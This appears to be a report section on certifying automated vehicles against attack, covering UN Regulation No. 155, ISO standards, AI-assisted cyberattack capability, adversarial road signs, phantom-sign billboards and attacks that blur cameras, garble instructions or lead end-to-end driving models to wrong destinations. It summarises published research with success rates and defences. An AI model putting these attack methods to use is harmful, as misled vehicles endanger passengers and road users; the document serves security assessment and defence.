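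The regulation requires manufacturers to have processes for keeping the risk assessment current and for checking whether their protections remain effective against new threats. A published attack can make a risk rating outdated, and so can advances in AI, even if nobody has published anything about the car.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how far they can carry an attack without human help. Its experts build simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses that the model must work through, starting from initial access. One is a company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

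The simulated networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company, and models face no penalty for setting off alerts. The test did not involve a vehicle, and a car may be harder to attack than an office network, partly because it uses unfamiliar protocols, keeps keys in dedicated hardware and has parts that an attacker can reach only with a cable. The result applies more directly to manufacturers' servers and fleet operators' offices, which are company networks, some of which can send commands to cars.

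Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' attack skills, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at tasks involving real software and hardware. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, against 17% for Sol, and on 63% of easy ones, against 14%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category.

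AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length, at 80% reliability, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At 4.7 months, the length would grow nearly sixfold between annual reports under Regulation No. 155 and about 200-fold over the life of a three-year certificate. At eight months, it would grow about 23-fold over three years. Neither trend is certain to last that long, but under either, a three-year-old assessment would be out of date.

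On the five-factor scale, an attack that takes up to six months of work and scores 29 points in total has very low feasibility. If an AI model cuts the work to a week, the total falls to 13, which is high feasibility. For an attack with severe impact, that raises the risk value from 2 to 5. This calculation changes only the time score, but a model that does the research would also lower the expertise score.

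Commercial models have safeguards against such use, and an attacker may not have access to the most capable ones, which delays the problem. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trailed the leading models by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 evaluations. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, but cautions that these do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

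Manufacturers can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do. An authority could reasonably regard such a search as part of the "appropriate and sufficient testing" that the regulation requires before approval. Manufacturers have an advantage over attackers because they hold the source code and can start before the car is on sale. Once a car is on the road, finding a weakness helps only if the manufacturer can still issue an update and owners install it.

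The regulation's timetable is slow by comparison. Authorities reassess a vehicle type when it is modified, but a new AI model does not modify the vehicle, so its release does not clearly trigger a reassessment. The routine opportunity for review is the annual report, in which the manufacturer confirms that its protections are still effective. Authorities could make that confirmation more meaningful without amending the regulation by requiring manufacturers to date each attack feasibility rating and state which AI tools the analyst assumed an attacker would have. Manufacturers would then have to revise any rating whose assumptions a new model had made outdated, starting with attack paths through their own servers and the operator's workstations.

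## Altered road signs and the cameras that misread them

A perception network is a trained model that turns camera images into a list of signs, lanes, vehicles and people. A few stickers on a stop sign may make the network misread it, although a human driver would still recognise the sign. The altered sign is an adversarial input, meaning one changed on purpose to make a trained model give a wrong output. In a hiding attack, the network misses a real sign, while in a phantom-sign attack it detects a sign that is not there, for instance because of a pattern on a billboard.

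A manufacturer could argue that an altered sign is not a cyber threat under UN Regulation No. 155, so it matters whether the engineering standards cover the hazard. If stickers on a stop sign cause a driverless car to miss it and enter a junction without stopping, an analyst applying ISO 26262 could list the missed stop as a hazard and give it a high ASIL. But the requirements that follow concern hardware failures and software errors. The camera, processor and program all work as specified, so the car can meet every requirement and still miss the sign.

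### ISO 21448: a misread sign without an attacker

ISO 21448 covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has failed. ISO (2022) attributes this behaviour to "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits on performance. A triggering condition is the circumstance that exposes the insufficiency. In one of the standard's examples, which is close to the case of an altered sign, an automatic braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

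The manufacturer first sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as no more than one accident in a given distance. It then searches for triggering conditions, tests the car in known hazardous scenarios, looks for unknown ones, and monitors the cars after sale. The evidence can include an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Stickers on a sign fit ISO 21448's definition of a triggering condition, but the standard does not apply to cybersecurity threats. A table in its introduction assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, and the effects of the car's surroundings, including passive infrastructure, to ISO 21448 itself. A road sign is passive infrastructure, and stickers designed to fool the car's neural network arguably exploit a vulnerability, so an altered sign fits both entries.

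ISO 21448 covers a network's misreading of a stop sign when a football fan has put a sticker on it, but arguably not when someone has placed the same sticker to cause a crash, even though the misreading is the same. Engineers can use the standard's methods in both cases, but its statistics work only when the sticker was not meant to cause a crash. If a car drives N hours without a hazardous event, the true rate is below about 3/N per hour with 95% confidence, so three million such hours would support a claim of at most one event per million hours. Like any record of ordinary driving, that claim would be weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

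### ISO/SAE 21434: is the camera's view an asset?

A TARA that lists only messages, software and keys as assets leaves out altered signs. This omission would not be unusual. FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reported that experts consider such tricks outside the accepted scope of attacks on automated vehicles.

If the analyst lists the integrity of what the camera sees, altering a sign becomes a threat scenario like any other. If the manufacturer chooses to reduce the risk, it must set a cybersecurity goal, test its protections and justify the result in the cybersecurity case.

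The attack could rate as highly feasible on the five-factor scale. Repeating a published attack might take a week (1 point) and a proficient person (3). The other three factors add 0 points because the information is public, anyone can walk up to the sign, and the equipment is standard. With a total of only 4 points and severe impact, the attack gets the maximum risk value of 5. But the scale has no factor for whether the attack would work on the particular car being assessed.

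### ISO/PAS 8800: robustness, if someone asks for it

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is the only one of the four documents written specifically for AI. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, and it would class a misread sign as an "output insufficiency" of the model. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document therefore sets no pass mark for sign recognition and instead guides the manufacturer in building an assurance argument for each project.

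The contents list indicates the evidence such an argument would use:

- safety requirements for the model, with metrics and thresholds;
- a safety analysis of the training data;
- tests of the model alone and in the complete system, both virtual and physical;
- monitoring during operation, and renewed approval after retraining.

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example for a trained object detector, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025).

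ISO/PAS 8800's coverage of deliberate attack is less clear. The table of related publications in its introduction omits ISO/SAE 21434, although Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* describes cybersecurity as one of the areas the document addresses. More importantly, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or application-specific documents such as ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving systems. In 2023, Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* listed an annex to ISO/TS 5083 under the title "Safety and cybersecurity for AI".

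A requirement to withstand altered signs must therefore come from another analysis. If the SOTIF team excludes attacks and the security team does not list the camera's view as an asset, nobody writes the requirement. The manufacturer could then produce a complete ISO/PAS 8800 argument for a network its engineers had tested only against rain, glare and dirt. ISO has marked the document for revision and could close this gap in the new version.

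### Rating five weaknesses for safety and security

One way to keep both teams from missing the hazard is to have them start from the same list of model weaknesses. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2025) does this for camera perception in cars that have a modular driving stack and drive themselves at least part of the time.

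Their workflow begins with one description of the perception system, which the HARA and the TARA then use in parallel. The HARA produces safety goals, and the TARA produces decisions on how to treat each risk. Unlike Li and colleagues' analysis of automatic braking, the workflow keeps the two sets of ratings separate so that engineers can compare them.

| Limitation of the network | Hazard in the HARA | Threat in the TARA | Security risk |
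|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: unreliable on data unlike its training data | Misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone presents an object or data the network has not seen | High |
| Efficiency: needs a lot of computing power | Car brakes or steers too late | Rapid scene changes slow perception; its outputs arrive late | Medium; low for late outputs |
| Explainability: engineers cannot follow its decisions | Failure modes stay hidden | Misclassifications that nobody can trace | Medium |
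| Plausibility: confident about impossible things | False obstacles cause wrong manoeuvres | Objects that make no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Robustness: small changes alter its output | Crafted input causes a crash or missed detection | Altered objects, stickers or manipulated training images | High |

The team rated nine threats, five as high risk, three as medium and one as low. The five include all three threats to robustness. The team also concluded that lack of plausibility matters relatively little for safety but more for security, because an attacker may mislead the system without triggering its usual safety responses by inserting objects that look plausible but make no sense in the scene.

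Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, unchecked by incident data or a panel of other experts. Some are open to question. They rated the feasibility of a sticker attack as medium because the attacker must be physically close, but needing to be close to an object on a public road barely lowers feasibility on the five-factor scale. They rated one hazard as C2 because a driver might regain control, which would not apply in a driverless car. They also included crafted inputs in the HARA, which requires an exposure rating, but nobody can estimate how often a car will meet a sign altered to deceive it.

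Their method ensures that the altered sign appears in both analyses, but finding out how serious the threat is for a given car requires testing that car.

### The first tests on production cars

Researchers have been testing production cars with adversarial road signs since at least 2019. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes signs that a commercial car's recognition system consistently misread in real driving. The researchers did not need access to the system's internals.

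In March of the same year, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) described how stickers on the road surface led a Tesla on Autopilot into the opposite lane. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that a person is supposed to supervise. Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot* reproduces the lab's abstract, which shows that the researchers had full administrative access to the Autopilot computer. They needed this access for the research, but the stickers could mislead a car that no one had tampered with.

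Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. In HARA terms, Tesla was claiming good controllability. That was a reasonable argument for an attentive driver with enough time, but it does not apply to an ADS, which has no driver to override it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes a later finding by Sato and colleagues that patches on the road could make a lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver would have time to react.

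### Four recent cars, thirty combinations

The most careful measurement of hiding attacks on production cars is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Earlier papers mostly tested academic models, and the few that included a commercial car tested only one.

The team borrowed or rented four of these five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they used or which car produced which result. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both.

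The original teams had not released their code, so the researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks, each in two versions developed on different openly available models. They had no access to the cars' software. They tested the six designs on five pairings of car and sign type, driving each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph on a car park roof on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

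All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never hid the sign and two hid it in all three runs, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. Both successes were with the stop sign, on the car that recognised both types of sign. One of the designs that worked had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper. Another design, which its inventors had shown working on a commercial car, failed on all four cars.

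The study is good evidence that an attack that works in the laboratory often fails on a given car, but it does not show that the cars are safe. Three failures in three runs rule out only true success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence. The low test speed may also have favoured the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres before a sign at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the camera has much less time to recognise the sign. The team estimated that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it includes all sales of all five candidate brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four.

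UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that stickers can make sign-recognition systems see signs that do not exist or miss real ones. On the production cars, the team had tested only whether stickers made the cars miss real signs, and only one car missed any.

For certification, the spread between cars matters more than the average. The published success rates would have led a certifier to overestimate the danger to three cars, and the 6.67% average would have led them to approve the fourth, which could miss a stop sign every time it met one of the two designs. Testing fourteen signs took a little over two hours per car, so an approval authority could test every new type. An attacker who owns a car of the same model could run the same test and keep whichever design works.

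### Why laboratory results transferred poorly

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason, which is that some cars store a detected sign with its location until they pass that location. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

Because the system remembers a sign after one correct detection, a hiding attack has to fool the network at every moment of the approach when it could detect the sign. A phantom sign has to fool it only once. Laboratory papers had averaged the success rate over many images. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three attacks to account for this memory, the rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 6.6%, 45% and 5.2%, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

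Memory does not fully explain the results, because the car that did not remember signs resisted all six designs and the car that the attacks fooled remembered stop signs. The cars' networks may differ from the academic models in ways that matter more, but the team could not inspect them. The rest of the driving system can also compensate for an error. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites earlier work in which an attack made a component miss more than 70% of its targets but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control.

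A manufacturer that wants to reduce phantom signs could require several detections before the car accepts a sign, but this makes hiding easier. Suppose the network has five chances to detect a sign and an attack fools it at each one with probability one half, independently of the others:

| Detections needed out of five | Hiding attack succeeds | Phantom-sign attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
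| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

No single setting protects against both attacks that hide a sign and attacks that make the car detect one that isn't there. Engineers have to decide which error is more dangerous, and the answer differs between a stop sign at a junction and a low speed limit on a motorway. An assurance argument should therefore include results for both kinds of attack at the setting the car uses.

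### Phantom signs on production cars

The most recent published test on production cars appears to be from November 2025, and it supports the prediction that phantom signs are easier. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to create patterns that look like advertising or graffiti to people but like a chosen road sign to a recognition network. They developed the patterns on openly available models, then tried them on cars from two leading brands, whose software they could not inspect. The attacks succeeded in 97% of attempts across two types of sign and several positions. In their wider physical tests, which varied distance, angle and light, the average success rate was 83.3%.

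The team also tested whether a misread pattern would make an automated vehicle stop unnecessarily, using a test platform for driving systems rather than the production cars. Their patterns caused an emergency stop every time, while the earlier attacks tested for comparison never did. Wang and colleagues had calculated that even a simple phantom-sign attack should often succeed once a car has sign memory. That calculation covers only whether the car registers a sign, and the earlier attacks' failure to cause any stops shows that the car's response needs its own test.

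Two brands are a small sample, but the result changes which hazard deserves attention. Most published work has concerned stickers on real signs, which an inspector could find and remove. Nobody inspects advertisements for patterns that only a car would read as a stop sign, and a vehicle could carry such an advertisement along a motorway, where an emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision. This is another way for an attacker to trigger a safe stop, and it doesn't require access to the car's network.

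### Maps and other sensors

A car could compare each sign with a stored map. Wang and colleagues did not set out to test this, but their signs stood on the roof of a car park, where a map would not normally show any, and all four cars displayed the unaltered ones. None of the cars, therefore, required a map to confirm a sign before displaying it.

A map is a good defence against attacks that hide signs. If it records a stop sign at a junction, an ADS can stop there even if the camera misses the sign. A map is less useful against phantom signs, because a real sign may be too new or temporary to be on it. An attacker could stop a car that obeys every unmapped sign, but a car that ignores them all will drive too fast through roadworks. A sensible compromise is to slow gradually for an unmapped sign and brake hard only for hazards that other sensors confirm. The map also needs protection, since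 someone who alters it on the manufacturer's server could mislead many cars at once.

Lidar and radar help less with signs than with obstacles. They measure distance and shape, so they can confirm that a plate is on a post, but they usually cannot read what is printed on it. They would help much more against another threat that Pavlitska and colleagues list, a sticker on a vehicle that makes the camera network report an empty road, because lidar would still detect the vehicle.

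An attacker may be able to deceive a vehicle's camera and lidar at the same time. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites physical alterations that caused consistent errors in camera and lidar data, and false lidar signals shaped to agree with the camera so that they passed the checks that combine the two. A second type of sensor still makes an attack harder, but a safety case that relies on this benefit should include tests that attack both sensors together, and it should not multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

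### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers train the network on altered images as well as ordinary ones. In mathematical terms, they look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over training images x with correct labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, L measures how wrong its answer is, δ is a change to the image and S is the set of changes the engineers allow. For each image, the inner step looks for the change in S that increases L the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce L on the changed image.

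The defence depends on S, the set of alterations used in training. Many early attacks added fine patterns of noise, so S often contains small changes to every pixel. Ma and colleagues' patterns look like ordinary logos and graffiti and may be far outside that set. Training against one kind of alteration is therefore weak evidence that a network will resist another. Engineers should state in the assurance argument which alterations they trained against, and include tests with some they did not. The inner step of training is also only a search for the worst change in S, so a network that withstands the worst change found may still fail on a worse one that the search missed.

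Despite these limits, adversarial training is worth doing. Pavlitska and colleagues list it as a treatment for the sticker threat, and it doesn't need a map or a second sensor. The 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes "robust learning" among its training measures.

### Certified robustness and its limits

Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that the network gives the same answer for a given image x and every altered image x′ within distance ε of x. The proof holds within that distance, however skilled the attacker is. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023* describes a standard on such formal methods, which can be used to prove that small changes do not alter a classifier's label.

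One widely used method, randomised smoothing, also works for large networks. The system classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer comes up with probability p, no alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Because engineers estimate p from a sample, the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence rather than certainty.

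For example, suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99. The certified bound R is then 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A three-colour picture of a sign, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, has 12,288 values. A sticker that covers a fifth of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5 makes a change of size √(0.2 × 12,288 × 0.25), or about 25. That is more than forty times the certified bound, so the proof, though correct, does not cover the sticker.

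Other methods suit stickers better, because they prove that the sign's classification stays the same for any change confined to a patch of limited size. The certifier then has to consider whether an attacker would stay within that size. The proof doesn't cover a poster placed over the whole sign. It also applies only to the images the engineers checked, whereas a car sees a sign from many distances and angles.

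Phantom signs are a harder problem for both kinds of proof, because each proof starts from a reference image and covers alterations to it. A billboard with a deceptive pattern can be a new image rather than a slightly altered version of one the engineers certified. The network may misread that image and give the same wrong answer when it is slightly altered. Certified robustness therefore offers the least help against the attack that succeeded on production cars 97% of the time.

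A proof about a sign classifier also does not extend to the complete car. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that formal safety proofs for the complex models in modern driving systems cannot be expected yet, partly because the models' behaviour depends on the data they meet in operation. Engineers can supplement proofs with statistical tests, the subject of a draft third part of the same ISO/IEC series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. These tests can cover much larger alterations, such as thousands of stickers of different shapes, sizes and positions. But they estimate how often a randomly chosen sticker fools the network, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

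## Attacks on driving policies learned end to end

A certifier can test a sign-recognition network on its own, because its answer is either right or wrong. An end-to-end system produces a path or a steering and braking command, and whether that output is dangerous depends on what happens next, so researchers have to test the whole driving system. In 2026 several teams did this with deliberately altered inputs, using openly available models and working almost entirely in simulators.

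### Recorded data and closed-loop tests

In a test on recorded data, the model receives sensor data from a past drive and proposes a path. Engineers compare the path with the human driver's or check it for collisions, but the path does not affect the recorded data. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves the car and so changes the sensor data the model receives next. Tests on recorded data are fast and repeatable, while closed-loop tests are slower and usually need a simulator, such as the open-source CARLA.

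Tests on recorded driving and tests in simulators can give very different results even without an attacker. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On frames from NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of recorded driving, four models planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. In three photorealistic simulators, with more lenient scoring, six models completed an average of 36%. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

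Guan and colleagues give four reasons for such disagreements:

- A recorded test examines a model only in positions that the human driver reached, whereas in a closed loop its own errors carry it into unfamiliar ones.
- Recorded tests often count a safe alternative path as an error.
- Other road users in a recording do not react to the model's choices.
- Closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulator and chance.

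Gao and colleagues repeated turns that three models had passed, but rotated the car by 4° at the entry to the junction. The models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 of those turns, each when the car pointed to one particular side. A wrong plan lasting half a second inside a junction turned the car by 3–6°. An attacker may therefore need to cause only a small error at the right moment.

Some open-loop measures predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same models on both kinds of test. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human one had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores, and the model with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's combined score, which covers collisions, leaving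 the road and progress, ranked eight models in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order). The correlation for its collision component alone was only 0.45. The model that best avoided collisions dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score. Eight models is a small sample, and none was under attack.

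### Distorted camera images

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on TransFuser and InterFuser, two end-to-end driving models that combine cameras with lidar. Both drove one 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The attacker could not look inside the models or send them test inputs. The team simulated three kinds of camera interference: sound waves that blur the picture by disturbing the camera's stabiliser, electromagnetic signals that add coloured strips, and digital changes that add ghost objects. The other sensors worked normally.

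The measure was CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7. Blurring had the most consistent effect:

| Images blurred | TransFuser score | InterFuser score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 (about twice a second) | 36 | 70 |
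| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every image blurred, TransFuser covered 65% of the route but had 11 collisions and ran three red lights.

The other two attacks gave irregular results. InterFuser scored 100 in three of its 18 attacked runs, but scored lower without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, TransFuser barely left the start when the attack affected every image, but scored 100 when it affected one image in four. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion covers something important. The study shows that these models can fail catastrophically, but it used one route and the results varied too much to show how often they would fail.

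The team also built a detector that runs outside the driving model. It checks whether the overlapping views from three cameras agree with each other and with those from the previous moment. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, compared with 98.1% for the best earlier detector. But it was trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the attackers did not know about it.

The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because the test included only 1,780 unaltered samples. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17% is consistent with that result. At 20 images a second, a rate of 0.17% would produce about 120 false alarms an hour, though they would probably come in clusters. A manufacturer would need far more evidence before letting such a detector stop a car.

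### Alterations that people barely notice

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked TransFuser and SimLingo with changes to camera images that a person would hardly see. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model, which uses a language model to turn images and text into driving actions. The attacker could calculate how the image-processing layers respond to a change in the picture but could not see the layers that choose the path.

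In tests on recorded driving from CARLA, an attack counted as successful if the planned path hit something, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. Depending on the conditions, 69–88% of attacks on TransFuser and 86–87% of attacks on SimLingo succeeded. Images prepared on one model worked much less often against the other, with a success rate of 13% from SimLingo to TransFuser and 47% from TransFuser to SimLingo.

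The team then ran SimLingo in closed loop on ten routes, altering one image in ten. SimLingo completed every route without an attack and an average of 17% of the distance under attack. The comparison with five earlier attack methods is more informative for certification:

| Attack method | Success on recorded daytime driving | Share of route completed in closed loop | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
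| PGD | 95% | 23% | 2.4 |
| AFM (the team's own) | 87% | 17% | 1.5 |
| FGSM | 79% | 42% | 2.7 |
| PerC-AL | 71% | 11% | 1.4 |
| DiffAttack | 60% | 5% | 0.6 |
| NCF | 32% | 0% | 0 |

The less successful a method was on recorded data, the less of the route the car tended to complete. NCF was the least successful on recorded data, but it kept the car from setting off on any of the ten routes. The recorded-data measure counts collisions and departures from the road or lane, so it misses a car that doesn't move. The collision count misses this too, although a car that stops responding on a motorway is dangerous. A certifier therefore needs several closed-loop measures, including one for stopping without a reason.

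The attack would be hard to carry out on a real car. The attacker would have to insert altered images between the camera and the driving computer, and each image took about 6.7 seconds to compute, too slow for a live video feed. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing patterns in advance and printing them, but they report no physical test.

### Garbled text in models that reason in words

Some driving models write a short explanation before they produce a path, for example that the car should slow down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 work this way. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled only the models' short text instruction, keeping its meaning recognisable and leaving the camera images unchanged. They could send text and read the outputs but had no access to the models' internals.

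The team tried up to 100 garbled versions of the text on each of 195 recorded scenes. They changed the targeted part of the reasoning in 76–89% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 42–63% for Alpamayo 1.5, depending on the part. They made the planned path substantially worse in 34% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5.

The closed-loop test used 50 simulated scenes and one random garbling at each step, without searching for the most effective one. The car still strayed markedly further from the reference path than in the undisturbed run in 72% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. The two tests define success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but small errors building up over a drive would explain the increase.

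Few of these deviations ended in a crash. The successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, and in some scenes the garbled text made it do so less often.

The models' stated reasoning was only weakly linked to their driving. When the reasoning changed, the path often stayed the same, and the path sometimes changed a lot with almost no change in the reasoning. A certifier therefore cannot rely on the explanation to show why the car moved as it did.

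The team's defence filter standardises the text and corrects misspelled words against a small vocabulary. It reduced the attack's success rate at changing the reasoning as a whole from 84% to 43%. It does not protect against altered images, or against an attacker who knows about the filter and works around it.

Most of these tests garbled the models' default instruction, which a manufacturer could probably store as fixed text in signed software. That protection would not work for navigation commands, which change with the route. Garbling them made Alpamayo 1.5's path substantially worse in 12% of recorded scenes. A speech recogniser in a noisy cabin can also produce garbled text without any attack, so the weakness belongs in the SOTIF analysis as well as the TARA.

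### Leading a car to another destination

*Beyond Crash* reports the result closest to a hostile takeover. In its attack, a vehicle drives ahead of the victim with a screen on its back and changes the displayed pattern according to how the victim responds. In CARLA, SimLingo and TCP, a smaller end-to-end model, each followed the attacker to the wrong destination on 34 of 39 routes. Across both models, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction and 20 of 26 with three. *Beyond Crash* also tested the attack indoors with small model cars.

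The study covers attackers who have the victim model's weights or a similar model, and attackers who have neither and rely on patterns developed elsewhere. In both cases the attacker needs no connection to the car and does not know its planned route.

The attack is designed to keep the car driving smoothly and obeying traffic rules, so a monitor that looks for collisions, hard braking or lane departures may detect nothing. A passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice either. A simple check of the car's position against its planned route would help, because it does not depend on the camera model. The check would have to allow for genuine detours, and the position signal would also need protection.

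### Why a success rate is not a probability of harm

The probability that an attack harms someone is a product of three factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(driving error, given an attempt) × P(harm, given the error)

A published success rate estimates only the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, usually in conditions that suit the attacker. Nobody can measure the probability of an attempt. The tests on Alpamayo 1 give a rough idea of how often a successful attack causes a collision. Attacks on its path succeeded in 36 of 50 scenes and added three or four collisions, about one for every ten successes. The proportion could be much higher in heavier traffic.

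Attacks often succeed less frequently in more realistic tests. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports planned collisions in 38.4% of cases when the attacker altered each recorded image individually, but in 13.6% with a single fixed pattern, which is closer to what someone could print. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani (2026) simulated pedestrians wearing adversarial patterns. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, while two moving together stopped it in up to half of runs.

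The definition of success can also mislead. In one test in *Off the Rails*, a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate against one model, although the collision rate did not change. A certifier should ask for the same test with a harmless pattern, to see how much of the measured success comes from the attack.

An attack's success rate is most useful as a measure of the driving policy's resistance. If a manufacturer states the attacker's access and effort and keeps them constant, a certifier can use the rate to compare one version of the software with the next. The rate is not an upper limit on the danger, because another attacker may find a better method and can choose the junction, the weather and the time of day.

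### What a single model removes from certification

In a modular stack, engineers can require the perception software to detect a pedestrian at a given distance and test it against altered images. A single model that goes straight from images to a path produces no list of pedestrians to check, so the requirement can apply only to how the car moves. A certifier then has to judge resistance to attack from whole drives, which cost more to test and reveal less about why a failure occurred.

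Other end-to-end models produce intermediate outputs, such as InterFuser's map of the objects around the car. These outputs are useful as evidence only if the path depends on them, and Alpamayo's reasoning can fail to match its path. A manufacturer that relies on an intermediate output should show that changing it changes the path in the expected way.

A single model also leaves engineers without a separate channel to compare it with. ASIL decomposition needs two independent elements, and one network counts as a single element even if it uses several sensors. TransFuser's score fell to 0.13 when only its camera images were blurred, although its lidar worked throughout the tests. Running two copies of a model on separate chips protects against a random hardware failure, but both copies will misread the same altered image.

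InterFuser has a rule-based safety controller that adjusts the network's commands, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with making InterFuser less vulnerable than TransFuser. But InterFuser still lost 98% of its score under continuous blurring. The controller relies on the network's predictions about the car's surroundings, so it cannot react to a vehicle that the network has missed. An independent checker would need to detect the surroundings without relying on those predictions.

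Retraining creates a further problem because it can change any part of the model's behaviour. Alpamayo 1.5 received additional training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Garbled text changed its reasoning and path less often than Alpamayo 1's, but on recorded scenes the newer model failed to produce any reasoning nearly twice as often (8.8% against 4.7%). When an attack on its path succeeded, its planned collision rate rose by 10.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for Alpamayo 1, though this result comes from a small number of scenes.

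Small changes to a model can have large effects. When Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters of openpilot's lane-keeping model, its success on turns in one simulator rose from 19% to 76%. After they trained it to recover from being pushed off course, it recovered in 23 of 27 cases, while a comparison model recovered in 14, but it did not improve on ordinary turns in any of the three simulators. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning on recorded-data scores made a model progress faster but reduced its safety margin.

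When engineers replace one module of a modular stack, the evidence for the other modules remains largely valid, though they must still test the combination. Retraining a single end-to-end model puts all the evidence for it in doubt, including any proofs of certified robustness. An attack that worked on the old version may fail on the new one, and an attack that failed may now work.

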